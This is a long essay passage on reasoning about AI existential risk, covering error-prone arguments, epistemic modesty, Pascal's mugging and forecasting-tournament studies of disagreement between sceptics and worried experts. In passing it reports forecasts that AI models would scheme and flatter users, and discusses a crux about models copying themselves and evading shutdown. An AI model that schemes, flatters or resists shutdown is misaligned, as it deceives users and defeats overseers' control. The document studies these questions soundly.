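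Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful people make mistakes. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. One safety analysis for a collider in New York needed around 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, far higher than the risk the analysis calculated. The analysis did contain a flaw, which critics noticed only after the collider had run for five years. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the possibility that the Earth had been lucky. After fixing this, the critics put the annual risk at less than one in a trillion, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a correct conclusion.

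Independent arguments can make up for weak ones. A study of whether a later collider could create dangerous black holes made three arguments, each covering the case where the one before it fails. It first gave reasons to think that the black holes would evaporate. It then argued that if they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. Finally, it argued that any that could still destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

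The arguments for AI risk share some assumptions. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses one model meant to cover every kind of AGI-related disaster, instead of following a single chain of premises. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, it estimates a 6% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control and 12% from all AGI-related causes. Carlsmith's figures imply about 8% if the first premise is true, so the two approaches gave similar answers. But Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, and the model was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, so the two may share assumptions. The comparison with displaced species also depends on AI pursuing goals that conflict with ours, as Carlsmith's chain does. If that assumption is wrong, all of these arguments become much weaker.

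### Do long arguments have a poor record?

A general distrust of theory would also justify 2%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their sceptics tended to doubt that multi-step theoretical arguments were much use for forecasting, while the worried group gave them more weight. Siding with the sceptics would be reasonable if such arguments usually failed.

Some famous calculations have been badly wrong. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. He didn't know about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the planet. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded fifteen, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. There have been similar errors in charity evaluation. GiveWell's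 *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports serious flaws in a leading source of estimates of how much good aid does per dollar, and Karnofsky describes his organisation's early figures for the cost of saving a life as too optimistic.

The same kind of reasoning has also worked. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position on their first night of looking. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing a planet closer to the Sun. That planet doesn't exist, and the oddity was eventually explained by Einstein's theory of gravity. Nobody could have told from the quality of Le Verrier's reasoning which prediction would succeed.

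These cases don't add up to a success rate, because nobody has collected a fair sample of long theoretical arguments and counted how many were right. Any informal list will be skewed, since people remember dramatic failures but come to think of successful theoretical arguments as physics or engineering rather than speculation. Kaufman's request for more examples was sensible, but even twenty that somebody happened to remember would not settle the matter. The claim that long arguments have a poor record is therefore an impression, and a reader who gives an AI argument 2% credence because of it is relying on much weaker evidence than the curriculum expert had for the 40% figure.

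Kelvin and the bomb designers went wrong mainly because their models left something out, and checking the visible steps would not have revealed it. An argument about AI could also leave something out, which could make the risk look larger or smaller than it is. The missing piece might be an easy way of controlling AI systems that nobody has found yet, or a route to disaster that nobody has thought of.

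Le Verrier could at least get an answer quickly, and some parts of the AI argument allow this too. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises onto narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use, some will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and some of those will seek power. Researchers can look for early signs of all three in existing systems, and a reader's trust in the argument should rise or fall with the results. But nobody can test in advance whether people would regain control after a trillion dollars of damage, and Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most about that step.

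## Willingness to act on speculative conclusions

Someone who has settled on a probability for an AI catastrophe still has to decide what to do about it. It is consistent to find Carlsmith's argument convincing and still not change careers because of it, since a belief is easy to revise but ten years spent on the wrong problem can't be recovered.

Tolerance for speculation is how far a person will follow reasoning that leads away from common sense and that nobody can check soon. It is easy to confuse with an attitude to risk. Suppose a charity can save 100 lives for certain or try something with a 10% chance of saving 2,000, which would save 200 on average. A risk-averse donor may refuse the gamble because the outcome is uncertain, even if the 10% comes from a thousand earlier attempts. A donor with a low tolerance for speculation would take that gamble, but would refuse it if the 10% came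 from a theoretical argument about something nobody had tried, because they wouldn't trust the estimate.

Risk aversion can be a reason to spend more on preventing an AI disaster, just as it leads people to insure their houses, while wariness of speculation can be a reason to spend less.

### Good arguments and clever bad ones

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex essay first posted in 2013, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in books such as *Ages in Chaos*, as a young man. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other. For example, Noah's flood can't be a memory both of the fall of Atlantis and of a change in the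 Earth's orbit. Alexander decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology believe.

Alexander calls this refusal to be moved by arguments one can't evaluate "epistemic learned helplessness." If false arguments on a subject sound as convincing as true ones, a convincing argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the right response is to keep one's prior. Alexander thinks most people are right to behave this way most of the time, since otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. Even the cleverest people he knows don't act on some arguments they can't refute, such as the claim that we may be living in a computer simulation.

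A reader who is convinced first by the case that AI could cause a catastrophe, and then by Narayanan and Kapoor's case against it, is in much the same position as Alexander was with Velikovsky. But Alexander could defer to archaeologists, and he notes that doctors can ignore exciting new studies because institutions exist to sift them. On AI risk, the people who know most about the subject disagree with each other. Keeping one's prior doesn't help much either, because the two sides disagree about what that prior should be.

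Alexander limits his own helplessness mostly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he is glad that some people never develop it. He thinks these people are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong.

### Borrowing other people's judgement

The philosopher Beckstead (2013), in *Common sense as a prior*, recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had the same evidence and were trying to be accurate. He would identify these people by signs that almost anyone would accept, such as success in business or science, because the people who impress us tend to share our blind spots. We can reasonably disagree with the coalition only in ways its members would endorse if they knew what we know, so he suggests testing an unusual view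 by trying to convince them of it. Winning the argument isn't enough, since an ordinary student shouldn't change their mind about evolution after losing a debate to the world's cleverest creationist.

Beckstead adds that people can be right for reasons they don't understand. Villagers in Java treated children with night blindness by dripping juice from a lightly roasted lamb's liver into their eyes. They then fed the children the rest of the liver, though they didn't regard this as part of the treatment. Liver is rich in vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A causes night blindness.

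He thinks his approach is weakest for unconventional bets that have a large upside, little downside and a reasonably quick answer, as some business ideas do. A career devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe offers no quick answer, so his advice applies to it in full. In 2013 he also expected that two communities where much of the early concern about AI began had biases of their own. One was effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of doing good, and the other was the readers of LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded.

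But Beckstead also uses common sense against some sceptics. People who say they are suspending judgement about the very long-term effects of their actions, and then ignore those effects, are acting as if the effects were very close to zero. He considers that a strong claim that most sensible people would reject. Likewise, a donor who waits for better evidence about AI is acting as if waiting were safe.

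Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, goes further than Beckstead. He thinks our own conviction should count for no more than that of any other equally competent person. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good judges, have the same evidence and have heard each other out. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say so too. If Adam moves back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves seems telling, he counts the leaves twice, since they already went into his 80%. If people's errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates will typically be about a tenth as far from the truth as a single estimate.

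Whether epistemic modesty of this sort favours the sceptics depends on whom a person counts as a peer. Averaging the medians of the two groups in the 2023 study gives 10%, and averaging their log odds gives 1.7%. A sceptic at 0.12% who regarded both groups as equally competent would therefore have to raise their estimate at least fourteenfold. A wider consensus might be far from either average, but modesty still requires both the sceptic and the worried person to change their estimates.

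Lewis distinguishes what someone believes "by my lights" from what they believe "all things considered", after allowing for other people's opinions. He thinks people should use the second for making decisions, but the first is more useful for research and debate, because a group whose members only deferred to each other would never discover anything. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but thinks that as dictator he should carry out the policy most economists favour. Similarly, a researcher might argue for a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe but advise a government to plan for 5%. Someone could also spend a career on an idea they think is probably wrong, because it would matter a lot if it were right and few other people are checking.

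### Knowing better than the experts

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* defends going further. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, summarises its central question as when, if ever, it is rational to act as if one knows better than leading experts. Yudkowsky thinks we should judge experts by their incentives and track records. His best-known example is his wife's winter depression, which an ordinary light box hadn't cured. He found no studies of much brighter light, so he filled their home with LED bulbs, and he reports that this seemed to work.

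That experiment was cheap, safe and quick, so even Beckstead would allow it. Yudkowsky's argument against modesty goes further. Advocates of modesty argue that because cranks also think they reason unusually well, nobody should trust their own claim to do so. Yudkowsky replies that most people who are dreaming don't know it either. By the same rule, we would have to believe there was about a one in three chance that we were dreaming now. We avoid that conclusion by using the details of our own situation, and he thinks people who have worked to improve their judgement may do the same when assessing how well they reason.

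Lewis would want to see the results of people with a reputation for being right when the consensus is wrong. He compares them to venture capitalists, whose bold guesses succeed more often than chance but still usually fail. He would take such a person's dissent as a reason to be less confident in the consensus, but not to abandon it.

Some warnings that sounded absurd did prove right. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Soon afterwards the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and in 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a new kind of bomb. According to Harry Truman's memoirs, Admiral William Leahy told him in 1945 that the bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives.

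Lewis raises nearly the same case as a problem for his own view. In the early 1940s, someone would have been right about the atomic bomb by deferring to physicists but wrong by deferring to explosives experts. Similarly, the astronomers who wrongly thought space travel was infeasible agreed with rocket scientists about the acceleration it needed, but weren't experts on whether anyone could produce it. Deferring to the right people therefore takes some understanding of the question. Lewis suggests looking at which group persuades the other when they talk, or at what well-informed third parties decide.

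Szilard also had an advantage that people worried about AI lack, because in 1939 he and other physicists could test whether splitting uranium atoms released the neutrons that a chain reaction requires. They soon found that it did. The story is good evidence that respected experts can be wrong about an unprecedented danger, but weaker evidence for committing a career to a conclusion that stays untested for decades. Lewis is probably right that many more mavericks have been wrong than right.

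### A train with many stops

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared following philosophical arguments to riding a train to "crazy town". A passenger might get on by agreeing to help people wherever they can do the most good. At the next stop, they notice that factory farms hold so many animals that their welfare could outweigh human problems, even if each animal matters only a little. Further on, they consider everyone who might ever live and decide that preventing extinction outweighs all their other goals. Cotra said that one side of her organisation got off before this last stop and the other stayed on.

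In Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris (2023), *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, Carlsmith discusses three even stranger conclusions. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of people like us, we may well be in one. If an exact copy of someone is certain to choose as they do, that person may be able to "control" what the copy does from light years away. And if the universe is infinite, the usual ways of adding up good and harm can fail to produce an answer.

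Carlsmith dislikes both words in the "crazy train" metaphor. Calling ideas "crazy" prejudges whether we can learn from them, and a train follows one line with its stops in a fixed order. He thinks the routes branch, and that people who reject the case for prioritising the far future can still run into the same puzzles. A train passenger can also be in only one place, whereas a person can take an idea seriously enough to study it without changing their life. Carlsmith sets a much higher bar for acting on an idea than for paying attention to it, and before acting he wants to feel that he really understands the idea and finds it convincing.

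The simplest candidate for a principled limit on acting on speculative conclusions is a probability below which people ignore a possibility, but that threshold is hard to choose. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, notes that the Marquis de Condorcet recommended a threshold of about 1 in 100,000 and the mathematician Émile Borel 1 in a million, while the philosopher Bradley Monton's is 5 in 10 quadrillion. The highest of these is 20 billion times the lowest. Whether a possibility falls below the threshold can also depend on whether someone counts a single donation or everything a movement does.

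People might also stop acting on speculative conclusions at the point where they can no longer get feedback. A discussion of *Effective altruism's implicit epistemology* suggests that people who give these conclusions less weight may be making a practical choice, since new evidence could show whether their models work. On this view, they can put off acting on a conclusion without denying it. That makes sense if the evidence is likely to arrive before the harm and waiting has few downsides. It also explains why someone might wait on the simulation argument, which gives no reason for urgent action, but not on AI.

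Refusing to follow speculative arguments past some point doesn't look arbitrary, even though any exact stopping point does. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence when an action is expensive, hard to reverse or requires dropping every other goal. A foundation can handle this by dividing its money. Cotra said Open Philanthropy does this, partly because it didn't want all the good it does to depend on one narrow idea of doing good. An individual choosing a career can't divide their efforts so easily, though many careers are easier to leave than people expect.

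### The mugger's offer

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tests what happens to someone who never gets off. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a reward the next day. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that he would keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. So the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is:

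1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics, and gives him the wallet.

Pascal has already said that he doesn't believe in risk aversion. If he did, he might accept every number and still keep the wallet. A person with a low tolerance for speculation would keep it because nothing supports the probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. Pascal had at least as much reason to choose a probability a thousand times smaller, which would have made the deal a bad one. The mugger can also raise the promised prize as high as he likes without giving anything up.

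Earlier in the story Pascal reasons better. He thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay him tenfold, but a much lower chance of a 2,000-fold repayment, because he doubts the man has that much money. An online reference article, also called *Pascal's mugging*, describes a general version of this response. It gives anyone a prior of only about 1 in 10ⁿ of being able to affect 10ⁿ people, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This has the same drawback Ord found in MacAskill's prior about influential centuries. The prior could be wrong, and someone who really could affect a quadrillion people would need almost impossibly strong evidence to believe it.

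### From one in a billion to one in a hundred

People often compare concern about AI to Pascal's mugging. In an interview with the writer Tom Chivers, he called AI a plausible existential risk but said it felt like Pascal's mugging. Whether the comparison is fair depends mostly on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger returns with scientific papers instead of magic. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and with a billion people alive at any one time, about ten quadrillion people could still be born. The table shows the expected loss from human extinction at four probabilities, assuming eight billion people are alive at the time.

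| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive | Expected loss of future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 2 quadrillion |
| 1% | 80 million | 100 trillion |
| 0.12% | 9.6 million | 12 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 10 million |

At 1%, expected deaths among people alive today roughly equal those of the Second World War, so someone could ignore future generations and still want to act. The same is true at 0.12%, the figure the sceptics in the 2023 study gave for existential catastrophe, which also covers a lasting collapse. At one in a billion, expected deaths among the living fall to eight, and any argument for spending a lot must rely on the last column. That argument has the same structure as the mugger's offer, in which an enormous prize makes up for a probability nobody can estimate. But a cheap precaution could be sensible against a one in a billion risk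 that astronomers had calculated from thousands of observed asteroids.

Szilard told a story that makes the same point about larger probabilities. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi described a chain reaction in uranium as a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it.

Even if a risk is large, people may not be able to reduce it. Thorstad quotes MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. They point out that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, where the risk of dying is about 1 in a million. By their figure, the spending would save 80,000 living people on average, at $12,500 each. But someone who gave $1,000 would supply only a millionth of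 the money. If the benefit is proportional, their chance of making the difference is 1 in 100 billion, far below the thresholds of Condorcet and Borel. The best reply is that people should judge a joint effort by what the group can achieve. Few people think it's foolish to vote in a national election, even though each voter has a tiny chance of deciding the result.

Thorstad mainly objects to where the probabilities come from. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell had argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. Thorstad calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit" when it comes without new evidence for the 1%. He argues that stories about the far future are as easy to invent as stories about extinction, and offers one in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever.

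Thorstad mainly disputes the "time of perils" hypothesis, the idea that existential risk is very high now but will soon fall and stay very low for perhaps a million years or more. The future is worth much less if humanity avoids extinction this century only to face the same danger in the next. He thinks the hypothesis is implausible and that its supporters haven't given enough evidence for it. A case for acting might still hold if it depends on one doubtful claim with a 1% probability. But three independent claims at 1% each have a one-in-a-million chance of all being true, and a dozen have a chance of 1 in 10²⁴. With a dozen such claims, the expected value of trying to save ten quadrillion lives would be far less than one life.

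Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said that he was explaining how expected value works, that the 1% was only an illustration, and that the Christmas carols are far less credible than the time of perils. So the two philosophers mainly disagree about a prior, as do sceptics and people worried about AI risk.

Their dispute also mostly concerns the last column of the table. The deaths of people already alive would be just as bad whether the following centuries were safe or dangerous. So Thorstad's objection, like MacAskill's doubts that this century is unusually influential, weakens only the claim that AI risk matters thousands of times more than everything else, not the case for serious effort against a 5% risk.

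### How speculative is AI risk in 2026?

In 2019 and 2020, when Cotra was estimating how soon AI might transform the world, reviewers questioned whether this could plausibly happen within decades. By the time of a later 80,000 Hours interview with her, the idea no longer sounded so radical. In 80,000 Hours's 2026 interview, the interviewer credited her with several early warnings, including that models would become more prone to scheming as they grew more capable and that they would flatter users instead of giving accurate information, though he noted that not all of these ideas were originally hers.

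These developments make concern about AI less speculative on both parts of the definition. The idea of powerful AI departs less from common sense than it did, and researchers can now look for deception in real systems. Someone who was waiting for some of the evidence before acting now has less reason to wait. Under Beckstead's rule, concern about AI also becomes more reasonable as more people outside the communities where it began come to share it.

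The later steps in Carlsmith's chain, such as whether people would regain control after a serious failure, remain speculative. In the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned from about a hundred experts and published in January 2025, experts disagreed deeply about whether people might lose control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it less likely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 interview with Cotra covered a thousandfold disagreement about how much AI will affect economic growth.

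Tolerance for speculation therefore matters less than it did to whether anyone should work on AI risk. Someone can now support safety testing because of behaviour researchers have observed, without trusting any long argument, and even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is high enough to justify some effort. Tolerance for speculation still strongly affects how much a person would give up to reduce the risk. Halting AI development would mean losing whatever medicines and wealth it would have brought, and moving all of a foundation's money to AI risk would take it from people whose lives a vaccine could save this year. Two people who both put the risk at 5% could reasonably disagree about either choice.

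## What happened when forecasters who disagreed argued for weeks

In 2022 and again in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people with opposing views on AI to argue for weeks, and their estimates hardly changed. This suggests that their disagreement didn't come only from not having heard each other's arguments.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger said that people who debate policy on AI or engineered diseases already rely on forecasts but rarely state them, and that the organisers wanted to make those forecasts explicit.

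Forecasters cannot be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk more generally, because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right and few short-term events are good proxies for long-term outcomes. The organisers therefore paid participants for accuracy only on questions that would resolve within a few years. On the long-range questions, they paid participants for correctly predicting what other participants would say. Hadshar, who worked on the project, says the process rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

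The 169 participants formed two groups of 80 and 89, one of superforecasters and the other of domain experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, they debated 59 questions and typically spent dozens of hours on them. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams from their own group, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read a summary of another team's reasoning.

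The table gives the median forecast of the chance of human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In the first three rows, the experts are specialists in the danger listed in that row.

| Cause of extinction | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Engineered diseases | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
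| Any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the AI experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%.

The two groups differed most on AI in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap on AI was about the same as on nuclear war and much smaller than on engineered diseases. Ratios matter more here because evidence multiplies a person's odds. By that measure the experts weren't unusually alarmed about AI, and their higher figures for every danger in the table look more like a general habit. But people also choose to specialise in a danger partly because they already think it is serious, which would produce the same pattern even if both groups reasoned the same way.

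### Four months without agreement

Neither side persuaded the other much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' theorem requires, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. The clues they offer are that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

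The first clue is weak, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is better evidence of bias, because participants had a financial reason to guess other people's forecasts correctly. But events in the next few years can't discredit a forecast of 0.38% either, so the superforecasters were just as free to look for confirmation.

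The two groups often agreed about the near future. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, a small difference compared with their disagreement about extinction. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

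Critics blamed the tournament for the stalemate. Scott Alexander suspected many participants were meeting the arguments about AI for the first time, and that a couple of months of discussion amid a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Damien Laird, another participant, thought people wrote fewer comments and messages as the months went on. If the critics were right, a smaller group that spent longer on AI alone should have come closer to agreement.

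### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The institute's second study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The researchers ran the study in April and May 2023 and published a long report in 2024. A journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), followed in December 2025.

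The organisers picked eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. Several also had strong records on short-range forecasts.

The researchers asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and most attended question sessions with experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each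 other's views.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest at the start | 0.0000001% to 3% | 4% to 65% |
| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics disagreed widely with one another. At the end, their highest estimate was 20,000 times their lowest, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 167. The most worried sceptic, at 2%, was very close to the least worried member of the other group.

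Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and another had decided that AI was more likely to take control without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it. The sixth gave no reason. So the small fall from 25% to 20% was due more to the news than to the sceptics. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

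### Did each side understand the other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap, starting with the one Alexander had suggested. When the project ended, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The worried participants correctly reported that the sceptics thought that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for AI risk was mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that the other side thought that AI was progressing quickly, that developers had strong incentives to be careless, and that nobody knew how to give an AI reliably safe goals.

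A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, pointed out that the sceptics' version of the worried participants' list omitted its first claim, that survival requires many things to go right. This omission was significant because the claim determines whether multiplying probabilities makes survival or catastrophe look less likely. Some participants on each side also complained that the other side had misunderstood them, but seven of the eleven sceptics and six of the eleven worried participants were satisfied with the other group. Only one sceptic and three worried participants were dissatisfied.

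In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about a catastrophe. Ignorance may explain some scepticism in the wider field, or people who aren't worried may see little reason to read about safety. But ignorance is unlikely to explain the scepticism in the 2023 study, where the sceptics' estimates stayed near 0.1% after 80 hours.

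### Putting a price on a crux

The second possible explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should have been able to find a good crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions that people answered in about ten minutes, and set aside about an hour each for four more careful questions.

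For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the catastrophe's probability if it happened. From these two figures and a person's current estimate, the researchers calculated what that person would think if it didn't happen. They then scored the crux by how far its answer would move that person on average. The score is:

value = P(C) × D(q₁, p) + P(not C) × D(q₂, p)

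where C is the event, p is the person's current probability of a catastrophe, q₁ is their probability if C happens and q₂ their probability if it doesn't. D measures the size of a change from p to q:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The researchers used base-10 logarithms, which reflect proportional change, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would under simple subtraction.

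The researchers use an imaginary participant, Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happened, her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28%, and if it didn't, her estimate would fall to 15.7%. D is about 0.0080 for the rise and 0.0027 for the fall, so the crux is worth 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice. The crux is worth about 2% of that, which was typical of the worried group's best questions.

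The median worried participant's own best question was worth 5.3% of the maximum, and the median sceptic's was worth 9.5%. Six popular topics were worth nothing to the median person on either side. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before release.

A sceptic with consistent beliefs can't expect to change their mind much, because their current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

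### The best crux

The researchers matched every sceptic with every worried participant, making 121 pairs, and looked for the question that would bring each pair closest together. For 49 pairs, it was a version of whether ARC Evals (now METR) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could work out how to copy themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid people's attempts to shut them down outside a test environment. The researchers used two versions of this question. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

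The table shows how it worked for the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the researchers called Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that an evaluator reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

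Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the report is, so the researchers used a chance between their two figures. They multiplied Blake's odds by Yael's and took the square root, which gives 22.17%. The average gap after the answer is then:

0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is a point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues instead measured disagreement with D, the sum of the change from Blake's estimate to Yael's and the change from Yael's to Blake's. On that scale the gap shrinks by 5.35%, and taking 5.35% off 22.7 points leaves the 21.48 they report. By either calculation, the best available evidence from seven years of AI development would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement.

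Most of the narrowing between Yael and Blake would come from Yael becoming less worried if no evaluator reported these abilities by the end of 2030. If one did, the gap would grow in percentage points, because Yael's estimate would rise a lot and Blake's would barely change.

Blake was unusually hard to persuade. Such a report would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, a tenfold rise in the odds, although that sceptic saw only a 1% chance of the report appearing. The median worried participant saw a 25% chance of the report appearing, and would still put the risk at 25% afterwards. Some in that group thought the report would show that evaluators were catching dangers in time, or would push governments to act. The median sceptic's odds would still have to rise by another factor of about 25 to reach 20%.

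For comparison, the researchers describe a hypothetical case in which Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI makes the economy grow explosively by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Finding out whether the growth happens would remove more than 99% of their disagreement. If the real participants had disagreed mainly about the next few years, some question should have removed a similar share of their disagreement, but none came close.

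The search may have missed better questions. Participants also didn't say how they would react to several surprises at once, which might have a much larger effect than one. If a single question could settle most of a dispute, people would probably already have noticed it and argued about that instead.

### A thousand years instead of eight decades

The third possible explanation concerned the more distant future. The groups gave much closer probabilities for a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. These included extinction, a halving of the population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a ten-point scale.

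| When the first of these outcomes happens | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this period | 70% | 60% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns may not add up to 100%. The worried participants expected any disaster to come early, and thought that if humanity got through this century it would probably be safe from AI. The sceptics thought the risk was spread more evenly over the thousand years, with most of it after 2100.

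The two groups agree less than their totals of 30% and 40% suggest, because the totals cover a broad set of outcomes and can reflect quite different fears. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that an AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a slightly higher chance than the worried group, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI and cause a large fall in well-being.

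The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 in the worried group, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Yet the sceptics also gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. They explained the gap by arguing that some essential tasks would still need a person, just as a few difficult situations had delayed self-driving cars, and that robots would take much longer to master physical work. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist in 2100 but not be widely used, because of its cost or because people had decided against it. The worried group's median was 4%.

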